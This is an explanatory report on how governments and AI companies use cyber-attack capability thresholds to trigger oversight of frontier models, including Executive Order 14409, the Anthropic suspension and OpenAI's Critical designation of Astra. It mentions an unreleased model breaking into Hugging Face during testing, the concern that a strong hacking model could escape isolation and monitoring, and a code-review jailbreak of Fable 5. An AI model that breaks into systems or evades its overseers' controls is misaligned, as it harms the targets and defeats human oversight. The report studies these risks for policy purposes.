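# Cybersecurity capability thresholds as triggers for AI oversight

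## What is a cyber capability threshold, and why would it trigger oversight?

A cyber capability threshold is a stated level of skill at attacking computer systems. When an AI model reaches that level, a government or the model's developer responds, most often by examining the model before release or limiting who may use it. These thresholds apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time. Several large developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, wrote such thresholds into their safety policies. In June 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to set one as well through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

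Developers release far more AI models than a public body could examine closely, because each examination takes specialists, computing time and weeks of work. Most of those models could not do much damage anyway. A regulator therefore needs a threshold, a rule that uses easily gathered evidence to pick out a few models for close examination.

### The four parts of a trigger

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a cut-off value and gives more scrutiny to whoever is above it than to whoever is below. The definition leaves out who makes the comparison, which matters a good deal for cyber skill. The report's example of a quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, with a cut-off of 10²⁶. A developer can work that number out from its records, but someone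 has to test for hacking skill, and the result depends partly on who does the testing and how hard they try.

Suppose a small country's AI office has enough staff for four close examinations a year, while developers release sixty models there. The office bases its threshold on how many of fifty hacking exercises a model solves. It could have chosen something easier to find out. SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, set its threshold at $100 million in training costs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best ones on general benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks). But the office is worried about break-ins, and training cost and general ability measure that risk only indirectly. The California report describes useful thresholds as compromises between what ought to bring scrutiny and what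 can be measured.

Next the office sets a cut-off of thirty exercises out of fifty. The choice depends on how dangerous a model at thirty would be, which the office can only estimate, and how many models will get there, which it can count. A cut-off that is too high lets a dangerous model escape review, which is a missed trigger, while one that is too low lets harmless models use up the four examinations, each of them a false trigger. Any cut-off also treats similar models differently. Here, a model that solves 31 exercises is reviewed and one that solves 29 is not, though a gap of two could easily be luck. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) objects to the yes-or-no thresholds that companies use now and favors estimates of likelihood, which are standard in other kinds of risk management.

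To decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, the office has its own testers run the fifty exercises on a copy that the developer lends. Developers could run the exercises themselves for less money, but one whose model is near the threshold would have a strong incentive to report a score just below it, such as 29.

The last part of a threshold is the consequence of crossing it, and its severity affects how the other parts should be set. In this country, a developer whose model solves thirty exercises or more must delay release for three weeks while the office examines the model. Models that score lower can go on sale immediately. A three-week delay is a mild burden, so the office can sometimes err on the side of caution. If the consequence were a ban, a developer could lose its product over a mistaken score of 31, and the office would need much better evidence for its number. *Frontier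 AI Auditing* calls for a similar balance between security and useful innovation, and for thresholds that rule-makers can change as the technology develops.

### What skill at attack consists of

"Hacking" covers several different tasks that the fifty exercises could test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, describes them as a sequence. An attacker looks over possible targets, finds a weakness, builds a way to use it, gets in, stays in, and then steals or destroys something.

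A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and a zero-day is a vulnerability still unknown to the people who could fix it. To find one, an attacker reads or probes a lot of code for rare flaws, such as a place where a program accepts more data than it has room for. AI systems became good at this early, partly because there was a lot of code to train them on. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, one system working on its own found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, plus some that nobody had planted. The international report cautions that success at reading source code does not reliably carry over to targets whose code the attacker cannot see.

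To use a flaw, an attacker has to turn it into an exploit, a working method of abuse such as an input that makes the program run the attacker's commands. Many flaws are never turned into exploits because modern systems have protections that make this hard.

A successful exploit usually gives the attacker access to one machine, which is seldom the one they want. Someone who breaks into a receptionist's laptop, for example, is probably trying to reach the payroll server. To get there, they must map the network, collect passwords, gain administrator rights and move between machines without setting off an alarm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, lists this movement through a network as a separate testing area in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, along with gathering information on a target, writing malicious programs, and tricking people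 into giving up their passwords.

Sustaining a long operation is a further skill, because errors compound. If an attack takes ten steps and a model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, it completes the attack about 35% of the time, assuming the steps are independent and it can't retry. With a 99% chance at each step, it completes the attack about 90% of the time, so a modest gain in per-step reliability can turn a model that mostly fails into one that mostly succeeds.

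In February 2026 the international report still attributed the limits of autonomous attacks to this weakness. Systems issued irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were, and could not recover from simple errors without human help. The report recorded no real attack that an AI system had carried out from end to end. The closest case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues recount that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI to do 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with little human oversight. All of this evidence predates the models of spring 2026.

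### Capability, propensity and risk

Every item in that chain concerns what a model can do, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes from what it tends to do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) borrows a stricter account of capability from philosophy, in which a system has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A low score is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do than a high one. A model that solves 34 exercises has shown that it can, unless the answers leaked into its training data. If it solves only 12, it may be capable of no more, or the testers may have failed to get its best work out of it.

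Cyber tests give little information about propensity, because the testers tell the model to attack. In a capture-the-flag task, a common exercise, they tell it to find a string hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. The score of 34 does not show whether the same model would ever break into a neighboring server when asked to tidy up a company's files.

Risk is the harm to expect after accounting for attackers, defences and safeguards. Suppose two models in the invented country both score 34. One has safeguards (refusal training, filters and limits on access) that stop nine in ten attempts at misuse. The other is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify it, and users have removed its safeguards. If everything else is equal, the expected harm from the open-weight model is ten times as high. If the country's businesses then repair half of their vulnerable machines, the expected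 harm from both models falls, but their scores are still 34.

A capability threshold uses a model's capability as a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises this practice because such thresholds don't specify how likely or severe a harm is, and often neglect outside factors such as who is attacking whom. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that the same capability can be manageable in one setting and intolerable in another. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers is broader. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it makes cyber offence one of four risks that developers must always assess, and has them examine a model's propensities and its affordances (roughly, the tools and access it has) as well as its capabilities.

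The Frontier Model Forum explains why thresholds use capability as a stand-in for risk by comparing it with the alternatives. A threshold set directly on risk would measure the right thing, but estimates of future risk are too uncertain to apply reliably. Training compute is the easiest quantity to measure, but more compute does not always mean more danger. A threshold set on outcomes is based on what a model would contribute to a particular disaster. This ties the model to real harm but requires realistic scenarios, which are hard to write. Capability tracks risk better than compute does, and testers can measure it more easily than risk.

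This argument rests on convenience, and it is fair as long as the threshold only decides which models get a close look. Examiners can then consider who would use the model, against what defences and with which safeguards. The argument is much weaker as a reason to let the score alone decide whether a developer may release a model. The threshold also misses models that have middling skill but tend to stray outside their task, because they score too low to be examined.

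### Why governments began with cyber

Chemical and biological risks raised concern at AI companies before cyber risks did. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each put extra safeguards on new models, largely because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. The threshold in the US order, by contrast, concerns only cyber skill. It appears to be the first time a government has made a tested skill, rather than a model's size or cost, the condition for a review.

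Part of the explanation is that many cyber tasks are easy to score. For example, a program can check whether a model has found a hidden string, and testers can repeat the check as often as they like for every new model. Testing whether a model would help someone make a pathogen is harder, because testers cannot ask volunteers to make one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers who run or publish such studies risk breaking national security laws or the weapons conventions, so they use harmless substitutes such as culturing low-risk bacteria. In cyber, as in any field, measuring uplift (the improvement in a person's results when a model helps) still requires trials with human participants.

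The other standing reason is that attackers and defenders use the same skill. A method for finding flaws helps attackers exploit them and defenders repair them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains that an attacker needs only one critical flaw while a defender has to find and patch them all, but an attack usually takes several steps, and the defender could notice any of them. Who gains from a new model may therefore depend on who uses it first. That gives a government a reason to see the model early, but also a reason not to forbid it, since broad restrictions could slow defensive work and leave a country less secure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers, interprets the June order in this way. It compares frontier models to sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses,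 and describes early review as time for agencies to probe a model for offensive and defensive applications.

Both reasons had held for years before any government acted on them, but in the spring of 2026 the models changed. On 15 April Liz Kendall, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, sent British business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026). They wrote that serious attacks had long relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that new AI models were becoming able to do the same work of finding weaknesses in software and writing the code to exploit them, at a speed and scale impossible even a year before.

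Anthropic had announced its model Claude Mythos Preview the previous week. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had found it substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. The institute also judged that frontier capabilities were now doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The letter gives no unit for these capabilities. Taken at face value, the new rate means eightfold growth in a year, up from a little under threefold.

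A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, described the same evaluation less strongly. It told operators of essential services that Mythos was "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities, though still a clear escalation. That is hard to reconcile with the ministers' word, "substantially". Some of the difference may arise because the ministers were writing about cyber offence as a whole and Ofcom about exploitation, but anyone trying to set a threshold would want to know which word was right.

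The ministers asked businesses to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain the government's Cyber Essentials certificate and follow official advice, because most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords. They did not propose a threshold or ask anything of AI developers. The measures they recommended lower risk by improving defences, without changing what the models can do. The US government also acted on the models themselves. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that it had ordered a voluntary review and required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

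## How does the United States government's cyber threshold work?

Crossing the US threshold formally obliges nobody to act. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a developer can ask the government whether a new model is good enough at cyberattacks to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can choose whether to let officials examine it for up to 30 days before other outsiders get access. Before the end of June, however, the administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back its own.

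### What section 3 of the order sets up

In section 3 of the order, as published in the Federal Register, Trump gives the departments of the Treasury, Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) and Homeland Security 60 days to develop the threshold. Defense acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and Homeland Security acts through CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. They must create a classified benchmarking process to test how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks, and set the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They may share their assessments with developers and researchers where they think it appropriate.

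The NSA director makes the final determination, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA. The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes it as the cut-off itself, while Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* describes it as which models meet the cut-off. The difference would matter to developers because a director who rules on each model can make exceptions, rather than having to accept whatever score a model gets.

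The framework is voluntary. While a model is still in development, a company can ask the government whether the model qualifies. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure. This access is subject to agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The public release may come much later than the release to partners, though press reports often describe the period simply as 30 days before release. For example, if a company plans to give its model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, a full 30 days of government access would start on 1 September, two months before the public could use the model.

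The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. In the same order, Trump tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The designation therefore also identifies models that defenders should have early.

The last clause of section 3 provides that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 as authority to require licenses, but they keep any powers they have under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that a private party could enforce against the government, so a developer who thinks the NSA misjudged its model cannot sue under the order.

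The order therefore specifies what the agencies should measure and who judges the result. It leaves the cut-off to a secret process, and crossing it leads to an invitation. The order also does not set out how a review ends, and it provides neither a pass-or-fail result nor a power to extend the 30 days.

### The May draft and what industry wanted

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but dropped it hours beforehand. He said he did not want the federal government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The lobbying firm BGR says David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly raised concerns. That draft gave the government up to 90 days with a covered model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

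BGR found only one other notable change. In the May draft, the three departments consulted the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology directly, while in the signed order they go through the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick became the central official in the events that followed.

Tom's Hardware reported that an even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory. When the order came out, OpenAI called for a binding national framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, to test the most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* points out that such a rule would also favor large, well-funded companies like OpenAI.

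Voluntary testing also predated the order. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to let the government test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had since made similar agreements with CAISI. The order added a threshold, a role for the NSA and a say for the government in who gets a model early. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the signed text was practically the same as the draft. He expected the industry to keep fearing that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

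### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had safeguards against misuse in areas such as cybersecurity and was available to the public, while Mythos had some of those safeguards lifted and went to a limited group. On 12 June Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that required a license before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

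Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report on the letter carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had to work out the reason from conversations. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which this found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one with the same level of capability.

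If that account is complete, the jailbreak gave attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an incentive to play the problem down, and it knew only what officials chose to tell it. According to the administration, as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

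Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, answered questions about the episode at a House hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI makes such assessments. No other department had reviewed the order because, in his view, the law did not require it.

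The legal basis was unusual. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. He cited a power over emerging technologies and a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it novel to treat access to a model as an export. The department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, since the software itself never moves. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether access counts, since a Fable user sends a prompt and receives an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's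 powers.

Lutnick lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, which he reserved the right to change at any time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day. Cybersecurity News (2026) therefore counts 18 days to the end of the controls, while *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, by the policy consultant De Mooy (2026), counts a 19-day shutdown.

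After the dispute, Anthropic promised federal authorities early access to future models for testing. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks. The companies would rate how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it does so, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it (Quartz, 2026).

The order's threshold played no part in this, because the agencies were still working on it. As far as outsiders can tell, officials were worried that Fable's safeguards might fail, and Section 3 measures only capability, not safeguards. In June the government was acting on its own estimate of risk, under a different law.

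### The staged release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability.

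That phrase is the closest thing to a cut-off that anyone has made public. It defines the threshold by reference to another company's model, but doesn't specify a test, a score or how close a model must come to it to count. The threshold also seems to be lower than the highest one OpenAI had set for itself. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, had not reached the company's "Critical" cyber level. In tests against Firefox and Chrome, it found the beginnings of an exploit but never produced a working one.

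OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June. According to Quartz, it planned to start with 20 partners, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said that it shared names with officials, who gave feedback. It called its participation voluntary but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

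CAISI did further testing while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July, a source confirmed on 7 July that the administration had given the company a green light. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. A White House official objected to the suggestion that the administration had given approval, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies. Two weeks earlier, however, another Axios source had said Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

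The public waited 13 days after the preview began, well within the 30 days the order allows. But the procedure differed from the one in section 3, which gives the government exclusive access to a model for a limited time before trusted partners get it. Here, the partners were already using GPT-5.6 while officials decided about access for everyone else, and nobody had announced an end date. De Mooy notes that it was unclear when the review period had started, what would have justified extending it, and what would have happened when it ended.

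### The framework of August

The White House said the framework was ready by the 1 August deadline but declined to publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, that the framework itself is unclassified but private, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that those companies and Meta had not yet seen the details on 4 August, hours before a White House meeting about the framework. Both accounts can be right if the companies saw an early draft but not the final text. According to TechCentral.ie, the meeting included all four companies, along with Nvidia and Microsoft.

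There is no sign that the government had published a cut-off by early December 2026. Outsiders know about the coverage from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. These people told Axios (*Scoop*, 4 August 2026) that a covered frontier model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. "State-of-the-art" had no clear definition, and a source told Fortune (2026) that "national security risk" had none either.

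If this is accurate, the definition has moved some way from the order's, which is based on a model's cyber skill. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, so a model that meets it in August could stop qualifying by December if three rivals overtake it, even though it can still break into everything it could in August. Whether a model is closed-source depends only on how its developer distributes it, not on its skill. The secret benchmark may still decide which models pose a national security risk, which would make the cyber cut-off one condition among several, but a developer who was not at the briefings has no way to find out.

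The exemption for open-weight models may not last. At the August meeting, officials told industry executives that they were considering extending the framework to these models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). For now, the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen are therefore outside it, though a voluntary American scheme was unlikely to reach them anyway. An American developer could also avoid review by publishing its model's parameters, which it can't take back once people have downloaded them.

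Neither the administration nor a company has to release a review's results or even say that the review took place, CBS News reported in September. CAISI used to publish some of its model assessments, but De Mooy writes that within days of the June order, the administration reportedly told it to stop.

### Astra, the September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The case of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model, illustrates how little the public learns about these reviews. In early September Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for government review and called the process "productive". It is unclear from his remark how long the review took, whether the NSA director designated Astra as a covered model, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Altman sounded happier than he had in June. The finished framework may work better than the improvised process did, or OpenAI may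 have started talking to officials earlier, but one positive remark from the company under review is weak evidence for either explanation.

On 29 September the administration added a second arrangement, which does not use a capability threshold. Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI). The companies accepted outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on what their models can do and how they behave, with cyberattacks among the main risks. The accord seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. Trump called its principles "morally binding".

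On 4 October, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate federal policy on AI. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to send him recommendations. Clayton wants the government to be "the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). His priority is a system for reporting incidents, which the task force may propose to make mandatory. Trump's announcement did not give the task force any power to enforce the accord.

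Members of the task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce by then how they will keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board should have met by then to check compliance. The deadlines come from a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The statement presents them as the companies' own commitments, and nobody has described a penalty for missing one.

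The accord covers companies that sign it, and none of its December dates depends on how well a model scores at hacking. The promised controls address models' propensities as well as their skill. But the companies will hire their own auditors, and no one has the power to stop a release under the published dates.

### Does release now depend on government approval?

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the news site Transformer's 4 December issue, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write that a Senate bill to require approval before release would in effect formalize what the administration already does.

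Kessler's testimony at the July hearing provides some of the best support for this view. A congressman asked whether the government could compel the next AI company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the path in the June order. His answer tied the voluntary review to a compulsory power, and a company that has watched Anthropic lose its best models for nearly three weeks has good reason to take the warning seriously. The commentary in Mondaq had predicted in June that taking part might be close to mandatory in practice. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, later said the country had had an informal licensing regime since Mythos.

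The White House denies this, and the text of the order supports the denial. So does some evidence from before the suspension. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others, then released the model without any reported permission, so approval was not a settled requirement at the beginning of June. It is also doubtful that the export-control power would survive a court challenge.

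In June and July, large American developers needed the government's consent in practice to release their top closed models. Anthropic could not bring its models back until Lutnick allowed it, and OpenAI waited for officials before it expanded access beyond the approved customers. This fell short of a licensing system, because a company that applies for a license normally knows the criteria and receives a decision it can rely on, whereas Lutnick kept the right to change his list of approved Mythos users at any time.

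There is much less evidence from the period since August, mostly Kessler's warning, which still stands as far as anyone knows, and Altman's remark about Astra. Transformer may well be right about the administration's current approach, but the public record does not prove it. Developers of open-weight models, and those well behind the leaders, can apparently release what they like. The clearest test would be a leading company releasing a closed model over the government's known objection, and none is known to have tried since Fable came back.

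## How do AI companies define cyber thresholds for themselves?

OpenAI sets two levels of cyber skill, High and Critical, and by September 2026 it had placed a model at each. Google DeepMind defines a single level. Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for other dangers but apparently no formal one for cyber skill, although the company does restrict some models on cyber grounds. Each company judges for itself whether its models have reached a threshold.

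### OpenAI's two levels

The levels appear in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy that governs how the company develops and releases its most capable models. OpenAI published the first version in December 2023 and the second, which contains the current wording, in April 2025. The policy covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

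A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The main bottleneck has been the small number of skilled attackers. OpenAI gives two examples of how a model could remove it. The model could automate entire operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems with decent defences, or it could automate both the discovery and the exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities", roughly flaws of practical use to an attacker.

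Critical also has two alternative conditions. A model with suitable tools meets the first if, with no human help, it can build working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, against many critical systems that are in real use and "hardened". A model meets the second by devising a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carrying it out from beginning to end, given only a broad goal. If someone told it to stop a port from handling cargo, for instance, it would have to work out which systems to attack and how.

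OpenAI separates High from Critical because it thinks a High model would lead to many more attacks of existing kinds, while a Critical model could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

When a model reaches High, OpenAI must protect it against theft during development and have safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access. These safeguards can include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring users and restricting access to people the company trusts. For large-scale internal use, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment, which here means the danger that the model causes harm without being asked to. Cyber is the only one of the policy's three tracked areas that brings this requirement at High. The other two are biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. A model that hacks well might get past the isolation and monitoring that OpenAI relies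 on to control every other risk.

OpenAI's 2025 policy requires safeguards for a model at the Critical level while it is still in development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The policy does not contain such a standard. OpenAI wrote that none of its models was Critical and that it expected to update the policy before one was.

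### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the press reported that OpenAI was replacing these rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) gave two causes: OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might have reached Critical, and an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI's own announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), was milder. It promised to "evolve" the policy and described a broader approach that would build on it.

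The wording of High and Critical seems not to have changed. When OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical, it repeated both conditions as they stood in 2025 and linked to the April 2025 version as the policy in force. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. There is no sign that OpenAI had published a third version of the policy by early December. If it had not, it had a Critical model before it made the update it had expected to make first.

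OpenAI did change its daily practice. It now wants a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are under control, before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It admits that its early safety cases are less rigorous than those in aviation or nuclear power. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. These reviews happen at fixed stages, so they don't depend on anyone first finding that the model has crossed a cyber threshold.

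In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It defines cyber risk more loosely than the Preparedness Framework does, covering models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

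### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Most large developers' policies have a similar structure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists several shared features, such as conditions for halting development and an intention to test models' full capabilities. The companies differ considerably in what they say about cyber capabilities.

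The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the cyber level when it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The definition is based on consequences and does not mention zero-days, hardened targets or autonomy, so a model that only advises human hackers could meet it if the advice were good enough. Google also sets a lower alert threshold so that it can give a model closer attention before the model reaches the critical level. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

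Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy long listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, without setting a threshold for it. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, appears not to have added a formal one. Anthropic can still act without a threshold because it decides on cyber safeguards model by model, as it did for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June. But outsiders have no stated level to check these decisions against, and can't predict the next one.

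Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework differs in kind because it starts with the disasters Meta wants to prevent, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. Meta then assesses how much a model would contribute to each one. If the model would uniquely enable the outcome, Meta stops development. If it would help significantly but not be enough to cause the outcome, Meta does not release it. The word "uniquely" makes the result depend on what else is available, so a model that meets the threshold for stopping development could later fall below it because a rival had released an equally capable one.

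| Company and policy | Cyber threshold | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | Removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | Safeguards against misuse before release, and against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Zero-day exploits in many hardened critical systems without human help, or new attack strategies from a broad goal | Safeguards during development; a halt until a Critical standard exists |
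| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Security measures, and a safety case before general release |
| Anthropic (version 3.0, February 2026) | Apparently no formal level | Safeguards and access limits decided model by model |
| Meta (2025) | Contribution to a named disaster, such as takeover of a protected corporate network | No release, or a stop to development if the model uniquely enables the disaster |

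Companies revise these policies often, and Google and Meta may have changed theirs since the versions described here.

### How OpenAI came to call Astra Critical

OpenAI began planning as if each new model might reach its High cybersecurity threshold before it thought any model had. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI expected scores to keep rising.

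In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. Later models up to GPT-5.6 Sol stayed below Critical.

After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI staff concluded on the evening of August 6 that they could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which gave no scores. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until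 it had the right safeguards.

By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This was partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra, so the delay can't be attributed entirely to the cyber threshold. Monitoring alone increased the compute needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

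Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Because OpenAI was worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

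The other evidence came from expert-led assessments. Astra attacked a hardened browser and produced a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

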